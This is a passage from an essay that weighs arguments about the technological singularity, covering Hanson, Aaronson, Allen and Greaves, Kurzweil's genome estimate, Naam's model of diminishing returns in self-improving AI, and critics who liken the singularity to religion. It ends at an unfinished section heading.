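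The economist Robin Hanson used the same historical data but saw periods of roughly steady growth in them rather than one smooth acceleration. He estimated that the world economy doubled about every 225,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial age. Growth therefore became about 250 times faster at the first change and 60 times faster at the second. A third change of that size would shorten the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, and Hanson thought intelligent machines were the most likely cause. However, he had only two earlier changes to go on, and any figure for the Stone Age economy is largely guesswork. Hanson also disagreed with Yudkowsky about the mechanism, and expected the growth to spread across the whole economy rather than come from one machine improving itself.

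### Aaronson's five reasons

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who studies the limits of quantum computers, shared Kurzweil's hopes but not his timeline. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson (2008) called Kurzweil "a humane idealist" and agreed with him on three questions of value. He thought suffering does people more harm than good, and he would hesitate for "about five seconds" before pressing a button that ended loneliness, disease and death. He saw nothing wrong with overcoming nature through technology. He also thought that if machines ever asked for rights with originality, humour and wit, people would have to grant those rights.

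Aaronson objected that Kurzweil expected exponential trends to continue almost undisturbed until they reached the limits of physics. Aaronson saw human progress as "a few fragile and improbable victories" over malice, stupidity and greed. He gave five reasons for not spending his life worrying about the singularity.

His most important reason was that researchers couldn't yet answer much easier questions on which the big question depends. He avoided working on P versus NP for the same reason. That problem asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mathematicians could state it perfectly but had no idea how to solve it. He wrote that they had sometimes climbed such peaks, but that even the greatest climbers could not see through the fog how far away the top was.

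He also thought that the more distant a goal is, the more likely people are to discover along the way that it was the wrong one. For example, the wish to upload brains to computers might turn out to be a prejudice of the early twenty-first century. Another reason was that other capable people were already thinking about the singularity, so he could be more useful elsewhere.

His fourth reason was the Doomsday Argument, an inference from a person's place in history to humanity's prospects. If civilisations double their numbers every generation until they exhaust their planets and collapse, more than half of all the people who ever live belong to the last generation, so anyone should expect to be living near the end. Aaronson treated this only as a check on optimism. It has little bearing on the date of AI, and a commenter, Michael Vassar, argued that it might even favour early dates for powerful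 technology. A disaster that only set people back to the Middle Ages would leave time for many more generations, so humanity would end early only if something could kill everyone.

Aaronson's last reason was personal experience. At twelve, he had tried to write a program that would pass Turing's test, and got stuck on the part meant to understand the question. Later he programmed football-playing robots at Cornell, and learned a lot about passing a ball but little about intelligence. He thought the field was making exciting progress but had a very long way to go, and he rejected the idea that a science must either be failing or be on course to reach its final goal within our lifetimes. If forced to guess, he would say that human-level AI was "many more centuries or millennia" away. After Vassar commented, he restored a proviso about "black swans" (unexpected events that change the whole question)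 from his first draft.

Aaronson's discussion of incomprehensible machines counts against the strong claim about the event horizon. Above a certain threshold, every computer can simulate every other, only faster or slower, so he thought people could still follow a superhuman mind in "extreme slow motion", even though some expect such minds to be as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. The pace might have to be very slow, since a mind that works ten thousand times as fast as ours does in one day what would take a person 27 years. Even then, a person can check every step of an argument without seeing why it works.

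### Ignorance in both directions

Yudkowsky replied in the comments. He said Kurzweil gives self-improving AI no role except to keep the existing curve going, and that "Moore's Law isn't going to work for doodlysquat on AI", because research breakthroughs are very hard to time. But he thought the same uncertainty undermined Aaronson's estimate of centuries. He argued that a problem feels very hard to anyone who doesn't know the solution, however long the solution will take. Astronomers know enough about what it takes to make a star out of hydrogen to be fairly sure there is no clever shortcut, but nobody understood AI well enough to rule one out. He added that flight and atomic energy still looked fifty years off or impossible when they were five years off.

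Aaronson doubted the history, because he thought physicists in the 1930s had quickly seen that a bomb was feasible if a whole country turned itself into a uranium factory. Vassar answered that most of them had believed a chain reaction impossible as late as 1939. Both accounts could be roughly right, because chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938, and the first reactor ran four years later. The timing mostly supports Yudkowsky, because physicists had little basis for judging how far off atomic energy was before fission was discovered.

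Aaronson had a better reply about AI itself. Yudkowsky had spoken of "AI's key", but Aaronson thought AI was like cancer or climate change, a problem with "a million little keys". A few general methods for training large neural networks have since brought much of the progress, so neither description fits. Those methods also needed enormous amounts of computation, which made Moore's law more useful for predicting when AI would arrive than Yudkowsky allowed.

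Another commenter, William Newman, had used hardware in this way. He observed that engineers usually find a workable design within about ten years of having affordable hardware for it. If the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was right, affordable hardware for human-level AI would arrive by about 2018. Newman's rule therefore implied human-level AI by the late 2020s, which was a much better guess in 2008 than a wait of centuries.

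### What Aaronson wrote in 2026

By September 2026 Aaronson had changed his mind. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), he wrote that the singularity "has already started" but is very unevenly distributed. He still unloaded the dishwasher, but he no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem. He decided that if he had seen the previous few weeks' news twenty years earlier, it would have looked to him like the beginning of an AI singularity. He also conceded that Yudkowsky had been right, and he himself wrong, about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes.

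On 6 October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes one of them, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for as long as he had known her. He also listed about a dozen other results, any of which he thought could have been "result of the year" in some area. A month later an AI proved a conjecture that he and a colleague had posed in 2009, and he wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) that old problems were "dropping like flies".

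In 2008 Aaronson suggested that a machine able to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, in a second or less would clearly be smarter than people. At a dinner on 19 November 2026, somebody asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he warned against being sure of such things. He woke the next morning to the news that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had obtained a proof from the company's models, as he recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). The models took longer than a second, but Newman had objected in 2008 that this standard was far too high, arguing that machines ten or a hundred times better than people at designing AI would be enough for a singularity.

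On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) wondered whether P ≠ NP itself would follow the next day, the next month or in a year, and answered, "Who the hell knows?" After two more results the following evening, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof was "not far". He hoped the singularity would be one only for people who work on hard mathematical problems.

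In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, William Gasarch (2026), another complexity theorist, recalls his guesses about when the Unique Games Conjecture would be proved. In 2006 he expected a proof within five years, but it took twenty. In 2016 he expected one within ten years, which was right. In January 2026 he expected it to take another ten to twenty years, but it took less than one. He gave his longest estimate when the proof was closest, much as Yudkowsky had said of flight and atomic energy. But his 2006 guess was far too optimistic, so his record is better evidence that the timing of breakthroughs is hard to predict than that they usually come sooner than expected.

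### Which of the 2008 reasons survive

The argument from unanswered questions has fared worst. Developers built machines that prove theorems without first working out what understanding is, so a list of unsolved preliminary problems turned out to be a poor guide to how long AI would take. Aaronson was right that we can't see how far there is left to climb, and in November 2026 he still couldn't say whether the next peak was a day or a year away. But that uncertainty also gives no grounds for saying that the top is centuries away.

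He has since abandoned the division of labour. In 2022 he took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI, and in 2026 he announced a university course on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He was right that a field can make progress without being close to its goal, but this no longer describes AI research. The strength of the Doomsday Argument has not changed, because it never depended on what computers could do.

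The warning about distant goals has held up better. Kurzweil expected researchers to find the software of intelligence by scanning the brain, but they found much of it another way. In the 2008 comments, Aaronson also wrote that by "the Singularity" he meant overcoming death and misery, for example by uploading brains. Nobody has done that, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not evidence that anyone will by 2045. Aaronson may be right that this kind of singularity is far off, even if he was wrong about AI by centuries.

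His idea of following faster minds in slow motion now describes what mathematicians have to do. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis takes up 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Aaronson expects that people will need years to reconstruct its ideas in a form they understand. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI's help and compared its central construction to something made by aliens. But she thought people could learn a lot from it.

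### A date that can turn out wrong

Kurzweil's defenders can reply to Yudkowsky that a trend gives a date people can check. Anyone can compare what Kurzweil's formula gives for 2023 with what computers cost that year, and Tuomi and Nordhaus could test his claims because he had put numbers on them. An intelligence explosion with no trend behind it gives no date. Good guessed the twentieth century and was wrong, and Vinge took his dates from the hardware trend.

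Yudkowsky could answer that a warning can be useful without a date. Geologists may know that a fault will slip without knowing when, and people who live beside it should still build strong houses. The argument could also be tested in a different way once machines begin to redesign themselves. If each gain leads to a smaller one, k is below 1 and there will be no explosion. Nobody could run that test in 2007, although Kurzweil's price data could already be checked then.

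But a date is useful only if it comes from a trend in the right quantity. Kurzweil's 2045 comes from the price of computing, which doesn't show when machines will take over the design of machines. Recent forecasters have instead tracked what AI systems can do. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, AI automates AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted speed, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. Benjamin Todd (2026), by contrast, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that his figures, based on continuing the trend to the end of 2026, had proved too low.

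These forecasters draw on two of Yudkowsky's schools, using a trend to estimate when machines could take over AI research and Good's feedback loop to describe what would happen next. Errors of this size are small compared with Gasarch's, probably because a forecaster who tracks many abilities doesn't have to guess when any particular breakthrough will come. But the trend reflects how fast people have improved AI, with growing help from machines, so it is a much weaker guide to the pace once machines do nearly all of the work.

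## Allen and Greaves on the difficulty of understanding the brain

In dating the singularity, Kurzweil assumes that researchers will learn how intelligence works from the brain soon after computers match its power. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked this assumption in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), an essay for MIT Technology Review. Allen had some experience of brain research, having founded an institute in Seattle in 2003 to map the brains of mice and people. He and Greaves thought software had progressed slowly because nobody understood thinking well enough to program it, whereas Lanier had blamed brittle code.

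### From fast hardware to a late singularity

A page by AI Impacts, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, breaks the essay into premises. In shortened form, they are:

1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
2. The software could come from a detailed understanding of the brain, from a working copy of a brain, or from an equivalent program that people build from scratch.
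3. Understanding the brain well enough by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of brain science, which is unlikely.
4. Copying a brain also takes understanding, because a scan doesn't show how the parts behave.
5. AI research is far from building an equivalent program, and is unlikely to speed up enough.
6. Machines will therefore not reach the human level by 2045.

The third and fifth premises rely on what Allen and Greaves call the complexity brake, the idea that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it and the more complicated their theories become. In a passage that appears in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". They also expect discoveries to come irregularly. Their examples include long-term potentiation, a lasting increase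 in the strength of connections that neurons use often, and neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to reorganise itself. They do not rule out a singularity, but think it will be "a very long time coming".

The neurologist Steven Novella had described a similar brake a year earlier, in The NESS's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). He pointed out that in the Human Genome Project, which Kurzweil liked to cite, the last tenth of the genome was no harder to read than the first. He suggested that in other fields each 1 percent of improvement might be ten times as hard as the one before. If the resources for research double every year, they take 3.3 years to grow tenfold, so scientists would gain 1 percent every 3.3 years. Exponential growth in effort would produce linear growth in results, and going from nothing to full understanding would take 330 years.

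Novella's factor of ten was only an illustration, and how long the work would take depends heavily on it. If each percent is one and a half times as hard as the last, each takes seven months and the whole job takes 58 years. Nobody has measured the factor, or found a unit for how much of the brain people understand. AI Impacts raised this problem, concluding that the essay doesn't give enough support for anyone to evaluate its claims about the pace of research. The fact that progress is slow and much work remains doesn't by itself show that researchers will miss a particular date.

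### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week later. In *Kurzweil responds: Don't underestimate the Singularity* (2011), he complained that Allen had paraphrased the title of *The Singularity Is Near* but had apparently "not actually read the book." Allen and Greaves's essay cited only Kurzweil's 2001 article. Kurzweil had written the book to answer the criticisms that followed that article, including the claims that software was "stuck in the mud" and that the brain was too complicated. The complaint is fair, but reading the book would not have settled the dispute, because the book describes progress in brain scanning at length without calculating how long the resulting understanding would take.

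Allen and Greaves had also objected that the law of accelerating returns isn't a physical law and can't be relied on to keep holding. Kurzweil replied by comparing technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of a single molecule, but the gas's pressure and temperature follow precise laws. In the same way, he argued, individual projects succeed or fail unpredictably while technology as a whole follows a regular course.

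The comparison works when there are many independent contributions of similar size. If each of 10,000 independent projects typically misses its expected result by 100 percent, their total typically misses by only 1 percent, because random errors in a sum largely cancel. The price of chips depends on thousands of small improvements, so its regularity makes sense. But if all 10,000 projects depend on the same missing idea, they will all be late together, and their errors will not cancel. Allen and Greaves thought brain science depended on ideas of this kind. Kurzweil's price data cannot show that they were wrong, because the data are about a different activity.

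Kurzweil (2006) did have some evidence from the brain itself, in the form of detailed models of about two dozen regions, including 15 that process sound. When researchers ran psychologists' hearing tests on their simulation of those 15 regions, the results were very similar to people's. Novella thought such successes were the easiest to get. Neurons in the first visual area of the cortex form a grid that corresponds to the field of view, which helps researchers work out what they do. The regions for language and planning have no such map, and nobody knew how a pattern of connections represents even a single word.

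### How much design fits into a genome

Kurzweil's main argument against the complexity brake is that the brain's design has to fit into the genome. Human DNA has about three billion base pairs. Each can take one of four forms and so carries two bits, for a total of six billion bits, or about 750 million bytes, which Kurzweil rounds up to 800 million. Much of the sequence is repetitive, so he estimates how much would remain after compression.

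In *One Half an Argument*, his 2001 reply to Lanier, he put the remainder at 23 million bytes, smaller than Microsoft Word. The 2005 book and the 2006 article give 30 to 100 million. By 2010 he had settled on 50 million, about half of it for the brain. At 25 bytes a line, that half is a million lines of code, and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski reportedly agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate the brain.

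Kurzweil's estimate is doubtful as a measure of how far the genome can be compressed. The best programs for compressing DNA shorten the human genome by only about a fifth, because mutations have made the copies of each repeated sequence differ from one another. The estimate is more plausible as a measure of how much of the genome matters, since comparisons with other mammals suggest that natural selection preserves about 8 percent of it, or 60 million bytes.

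The exact number makes little difference, because the finished brain holds so much more. The neuroscience paper *Lost in translation* cites an estimate that the brain's connections alone store 10¹⁴ bits, assuming only one bit each, which is about 17,000 times the capacity of the whole uncompressed genome. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador explains that the worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, few enough for its genome to specify every connection. The human brain has far too many for that, so the human genome can only supply rules for growing them.

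Kurzweil illustrates such rules with the cerebellum, which helps people learn movements and contains more than half of the brain's neurons. He says that a few thousand bytes of DNA describe four types of neuron and how to connect them, and that the growing brain repeats this module ten billion times with a little randomness. He compares the process to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate picture generated by a formula of about six characters.

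In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, the biologist P. Z. Myers argues that this misses the difficulty. He points out that cells switch genes on and off in response to their neighbours and their own history, so deriving a brain from DNA would require simulating its whole development. One of his examples is RHEB, a small protein that takes up about 12 bytes by Kurzweil's reckoning. To learn its function, biologists had to change the activity of one protein at a time and measure what happened to the others, because they couldn't work it out from those bytes.

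Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to decode the brain from the genome and was only using the genome to set an upper limit on the complexity of the brain's design. Myers (2010) rejected that argument too in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*. He wrote that nobody would count the transistors in an Intel processor and announce that this limits the complexity of Microsoft Word.

The processor is a weak comparison, because programmers write Word separately and add it to the machine. Kurzweil would be right that the brain's design contains no more information than the genome if a brain developed from its genome and the laws of physics alone, but brains also take in information from their surroundings. Novella notes that the visual cortex organises itself properly only if the eyes receive light, and the language areas only if a child hears language. Kurzweil had limited his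 claim to the brain "prior to" its interaction with the environment, and Novella answered that no such brain exists. The genome therefore limits the information in the rules for growing a brain, but the critics were talking about the brain that develops from them.

Even for the rules, length doesn't measure difficulty. The formula for the Mandelbrot set is very short, yet for decades mathematicians had no exact expression for the set's area and estimated it by having computers count points. Short rules can also be very hard to find. There are 2 to the power of 200 million different files of 25 million bytes, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years and, by Zador's account, countless quadrillions of animals to produce the wiring rules that brains use now.

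The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger makes the strongest claim of this kind in *The Self-Assembling Brain*. He argues that no blueprint of the finished brain exists, and that its information unfolds only through growth, which takes time and energy. TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021) explains that each step of growth changes which genes can become active next, so the only way to get the result is to run the whole process.

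Experiments with artificial networks partly support both sides. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) used a small "genome" network to generate the connections of a much larger one. Descriptions hundreds of times smaller than the large network could give it much of its ability before it had learned anything. This supports Kurzweil's view that compact rules can produce a capable brain. But the researchers found those rules by training, not by examining the large network and working out its principles, which left open how anyone would extract the corresponding rules from a real brain.

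### Copying a brain without understanding it

In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), Lincoln Cannon, a writer on transhumanism, argued that both sides were wrong to focus on understanding the brain, because people can simulate systems they don't understand. He said brain scanners were improving exponentially, so engineers would eventually copy a brain in enough detail for the copy to think, even if nobody knew how. Three months earlier, in *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding* (2011), he had given the same answer to the neuroscientist David Linden, while accepting Linden's view that understanding of the brain was growing only linearly.

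In *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson quotes Kurzweil as saying that he had never proposed to simulate a whole brain "bottom up" without understanding it. ("Ems" are emulated brains.) Kurzweil wanted researchers to learn how types of neurons and groups of neurons work, then use the same methods in AI. Hanson thought emulation was more likely to succeed because he expected understanding the brain to take so long.

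Allen and Greaves also objected to the copying proposal. In a comparison quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they said that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight without also knowing how the parts work together. Cannon agreed that a copy must include the brain's activity over time, but saw no reason why scanners shouldn't get better at recording it.

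In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam fully believed that copying a brain was possible. But the best scanners that leave a person alive could not distinguish anything smaller than a group of about 10,000 neurons, and he judged their progress "glacial". Electron microscopes can show single connections, but only in a dead brain that has been hardened with plastic and cut into slices 30 nanometres thick. Copying a brain would also require an enormous amount of data. In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex that required 1.4 million billion bytes of images, and a whole brain is more than a million times larger.

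Naam also doubted that anyone knew how much detail a copy of a brain needs. An IBM simulation had reached 1.6 billion neurons, about the size of a cat's brain, running 600 times slower than real time. But its neurons had no receptors for drugs or for the brain's own chemical signals, so it couldn't show what an antidepressant does. It also left out glial cells, which support neurons and help with thinking. Naam allowed that such details might not matter, just as engineers don't need to simulate every molecule in a bridge.

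Simulations of small brains offer a test of how hard brains are to understand. Biologists published the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans in 1986, but thirty years later no simulation built from it had reproduced the full range of the worm's behaviour. The diagram didn't show how strong the connections were, and it didn't reliably show which ones excite a neuron and which inhibit it. Researchers had more success with the fruit fly. In 2024 a team combined a wiring diagram of more than 125,000 neurons with predictions of the chemical each neuron releases, and used the same simple firing rule for every neuron. The simulation correctly predicted many of the neurons that control feeding.

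Cannon was therefore right that a copy of a brain can reproduce some of what the brain does before anyone fully understands it, although the fly's modellers needed chemistry as well as anatomy. The forecasts for human brains failed. A commenter on Myers's second post cited the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who thought a computer could simulate a whole human brain within ten years. Markram initiated the Human Brain Project, which received hundreds of millions of euros from the European Union and ended in 2023 without such a simulation.

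### Gains that cost more each time

Good's intelligence explosion requires each machine to be able to design a better one. Naam also argued that these improvements would shrink, even after somebody had built a very intelligent machine. He compared the task to chemistry, where exact calculations become hopeless beyond a few electrons, and even the fastest approximations take four times as much work when the number of particles doubles.

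Suppose designing a mind of intelligence I takes work proportional to I². A human team with a combined intelligence of 1 does four units of work to design an AI with an intelligence of 2. That AI can do twice as much work as the team in the same time, or eight units. It can therefore design a mind with an intelligence of √8 = 2.83, which is 41 percent better than itself. That mind's successor reaches 3.36, a gain of 19 percent. The gains keep shrinking, and no AI in the series passes 4, twice the level of the first.

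In the original version of his post, which Gwern quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Naam said that the first AI could only design one 70 percent as intelligent as itself. That was a mistake, because by the same rule the human team could never have designed a mind better than its own.

Under the corrected arithmetic, if the work grows as I^k, a mind of intelligence I can design one with an intelligence of 2 × I^(1/k), and the series approaches 2^(k/(k − 1)).

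| Value of k | Limit, as a multiple of the team's intelligence |
|---|---|
| 1 | none; intelligence doubles every time |
| 1.1 | 2,048 |
| 1.25 | 32 |
| 1.5 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.8 |

Naam concluded that there is no runaway unless the difficulty is linear or very close to it. Strictly speaking, he is right, since the series has a limit for every k above 1, but that limit can be very high. At k = 1.25, the machines would end up 32 times as intelligent as the team that built the first one, which would be enough to transform the world. Nobody knows the value of k for designing minds, and it can't be inferred from chemistry.

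Gwern's main objection is that Naam's model keeps resources fixed. If each AI has twice as much computing power as the one before, Naam's rule with k = 2 gives intelligences of 2, 4, 8 and 16, with no limit as long as the computing power keeps doubling. Gwern also argues that real problems rarely need exact solutions. For example, finding the shortest route through many cities is hard, but by 2007 programs had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible length.

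Naam gives Intel as an example of a superhuman intelligence that already improves itself. It uses tens of thousands of people and their computers to design better processors, which then help design the next ones. The result was Moore's law rather than an explosion, which is good evidence that a feedback loop can produce steady growth. But Intel could improve only its engineers' tools, while an AI company could improve and copy the engineers themselves.

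Soon after Naam's posts appeared, the novelist William Hertling wrote a rebuttal, *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014). He compares the question to the Drake equation for the number of alien civilisations, whose factors nobody knows well enough to get a definite answer. Later work similarly treats Naam's question as a matter of measurement. *The AI explosion might never happen* describes a model in which software on fixed hardware improves faster and faster if the returns to research are above a threshold, and slower and slower if they are below it. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* likewise covers both explosions and gains that quickly fizzle out.

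### How the software came

Progress on protein folding was an early sign of how AI would advance. Myers had called folding an unsolved first step towards simulating a brain, and Naam had used it as an example of a problem that trillions of times more computing power hadn't solved. In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins it was tested on about as accurately as laboratory experiments do. It was a neural network that had learned from about 170,000 known structures, and it did not simulate the physics of folding. Myers had also predicted that by 2020 no computer would derive all of a protein's functions from its sequence, and he was right, because a protein's shape does not reveal everything it does.

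The general AI systems that now prove theorems came about in a similar way, without anyone first working out a theory of cognition or copying a brain. Developers trained very large neural networks to predict the next word in huge collections of text, then trained them further on human feedback and on tasks with answers a computer can check.

This refutes Allen and Greaves's central premise that nobody could create the software "without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition". They had considered building it from scratch, but underestimated how far that approach could go. They may still be right about neuroscience, because the complexity brake could slow the study of the brain for another century. It could do so without slowing AI, since AI researchers have made progress without first understanding the brain.

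Allen and Greaves observed that children acquire general knowledge of the world first and refine it for particular areas later, whereas AI researchers had built narrow systems and hoped to combine them into a general one. This criticism turned out to be good advice, as modern developers train models on a wide range of material first and specialise them afterwards. Naam's forecast was also partly right. He expected that no company would want a machine with feelings, but that there would be strong demand for an AI assistant that could carry out complex instructions. He underestimated how much general ability such an assistant would need and how much companies would spend to provide it.

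Hiesinger also doubted that this approach would produce anything close to human intelligence, because artificial networks start with little information in their connections and get nearly all their ability from learning, as Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger* explains. Learning has nevertheless achieved a great deal. Training does resemble growth in one respect he stressed, since developers must run the whole process to get the finished network.

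Given how language models are built, Kurzweil's genome argument looks better than his account of where software would come from. A few hundred lines of code can define a large language model and its training, though the finished network has billions or trillions of numerical settings. A compact design that learns from a rich environment can therefore produce something very capable, as he said of the brain. But researchers arrived at the design mostly through trial and error with machines. Neurons inspired the first artificial networks, and studies of vision influenced some later ones, but the methods behind today's language models draw little on the brain scans he was counting on.

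The other surprise for Kurzweil is how fast software improved, since he had expected hardware to lead and software to catch up. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so developers need only a sixth of the computation to reach the same level of ability. At that rate, efficiency doubles about every four and a half months, while computing per dollar on leading AI chips took at least two and a half years to double for operations of the same precision. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main cause of the recent growth in what models can do.

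Hardware still matters, because researchers find better algorithms by running large experiments. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Neural networks had existed for decades before cheap graphics processors made it practical to train large ones. Kurzweil was right that capable AI would require cheap computation, and many of his critics gave this too little weight.

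But Kurzweil's calculation compared the wrong quantities. He asked when $1,000 would buy a machine that computes as fast as a brain. That concerns the cost of running a mind, and creating one has a separate cost. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. At Kurzweil's rate for the brain, 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 10²⁶ operations would take more than 300 years. Companies used thousands of chips at once instead of waiting for a $1,000 machine to do this work. When they could do it therefore depended on how much they were willing to spend and how efficient their algorithms were, and a chart of computing per dollar shows neither.

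Recent data from OpenAI don't fit a smooth curve either. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), the AI evaluator METR calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Earlier research suggested that progress should slow down. Kaplan and colleagues had found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that ten times as much computation lowers the loss by only about 11 percent, so each further improvement takes far more computation than the last, much as Novella and Naam expected of intelligence. Better methods had more than made up for this growing need for computation. Allen and Greaves expected sudden changes of pace in science, though they expected them to delay AI, and no one would have predicted this one from a chart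 of hardware prices.

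## The charge that the singularity is a religion

Besides powerful machines, Kurzweil expects people to stop ageing, the dead to return as convincing copies, and intelligence to spread until the universe wakes up. Many critics reply that this is religion in technical language. Lanier called it an eschatology in 2000, and *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) makes a similar comparison about today's enthusiasm for AI.

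Some critics who call the singularity a religion mean that the story has the same form as Christian belief about the end of the world. Others mean that people believe it because it meets a religious need, and others conclude that it must be false or at least unsupported. Comparing texts can show the resemblance, but not why people believe the story. Even if it does meet a religious need, the forecast could still be right, because people sometimes want to believe things that are true. The need would matter if it had led forecasters to misjudge the evidence, for example by choosing dates that suit them, and critics can check for such errors.

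### The Rapture of the nerds

Many American evangelical Christians believe in the Rapture, when Jesus will return and lift true believers into heaven without their dying. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* quotes a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), who calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". She is mocking people who, in the novel, turn out to be right.

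MacLeod probably didn't invent the joke. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), an online discussion of Stross and Doctorow's novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*, the novelist Charles Stross said that MacLeod had picked it up elsewhere. Stross called himself "a skeptic, not a hater" and thought it would be rather nice if the singularity happened. "Rapture" wasn't always an insult, since some enthusiasts spoke of the "techno-rapture" themselves and expected it in about 2035, according to a page by the Long Now Foundation.

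Kelly compared the singularity to the Rapture on his blog, The Technium, in the essay where he argued that the singularity always seems near. At the Rapture, believers receive repaired bodies and minds full of eternal wisdom. In Kurzweil's story, anyone who survives until the 2040s can become immortal, because superhuman intelligence will copy their mind or keep repairing it. Kelly found the two hopes "almost identical".

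He then gave reasons for doubt that don't depend on the comparison with the Rapture. One is that superhuman AI would not guarantee immortality. It may be impossible to move a person's self into a machine, people may dislike the new bodies engineers offer them, and intelligence alone may not overcome death quickly. Another is that a mind can be far more intelligent than others and still be unable to build one more intelligent than itself, just as a chimpanzee is much cleverer than an ant but can't make a cleverer chimpanzee.

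Kelly's doubt about building better minds looks weaker than it did in 2006, because people have since built machines that prove theorems better than humans do, and those machines now do part of the work of AI research. Immortality, the part of the forecast that most resembles religion, has the least evidence behind it. Kelly's doubt about it is as strong as it was, because a machine's ability to prove theorems isn't evidence about whether a copied mind would still be the same person.

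### Lanier and Horgan in 2010

Lanier returned to the subject in his book *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010). In an excerpt, *Jaron Lanier on Staying Human*, he remembers the paintings of the Rapture that hung in gas stations and hardware stores in rural New Mexico when he was growing up. They usually showed cars crashing because their virtuous drivers had just vanished. He writes that books about the singularity are as common in computer science departments as Rapture pictures are in evangelical bookstores.

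He grants that humanity may turn into something far better over thousands or millions of years, and hopes it will. But he thinks timing separates sanity from fanaticism. Someone who thinks the Rapture is imminent may neglect the problems of this life, or even welcome wars that seem to bring it closer. Similarly, an engineer who expects the singularity soon may stop designing technology to serve people. This is a fair warning about the effects of a false belief, but it assumes that the belief is false. If the singularity really were near, it could be reasonable to change priorities, just as it is reasonable to stop painting a house when a hurricane is due tomorrow.

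Lanier also argues that the Rapture and the singularity "can never be verified by the living". In the versions he describes, people either die and continue as software or vanish before they notice anything. His objection is fair for uploading (copying a mind into a computer), since nobody can confirm from outside that the copy is conscious. But Kurzweil also predicts that machines will design better machines and that medicine will stop ageing, and living people could check both predictions.

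*The Wonders of Man in the Age of Simulations*, an essay in The Fortnightly Review on Lanier's book, concludes that his underlying disagreement with Kurzweil is about what a human being is. Kurzweil sees people as creatures that know and master the world, while Lanier thinks they have a mysterious consciousness that no machine can imitate. If so, Lanier's position also involves something like faith, as he half admitted in 2000, and calling only one side religious is misleading.

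The science journalist John Horgan was ruder in *Singularity Schtick*, a 2010 blog post for Scientific American. He referred to the singularity "cult" and said that a conference where he had debated Kurzweil was "a revival meeting for the faithful". A New York Times article had annoyed him by implying, as he read it, that an idea with so many accomplished supporters deserved to be taken seriously. Horgan answered that he knew accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith didn't make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible.

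That is a good reply to an argument from famous supporters, but it gives no reason to think they are wrong. Horgan took his reasons from biology: ten years after scientists announced a first draft of the human genome, medicine had gained little from it, drugs for Alzheimer's disease kept failing, and neuroscientists kept finding new layers of complexity in the brain. None of these points depends on the word "cult". He ended by wondering whether Kurzweil still believed his own forecasts or was only promoting his books, films and health supplements. If Kurzweil was only promoting them, a religious need could explain why his customers believed the forecasts, but not why he made them.

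### Parallels with ancient apocalypses

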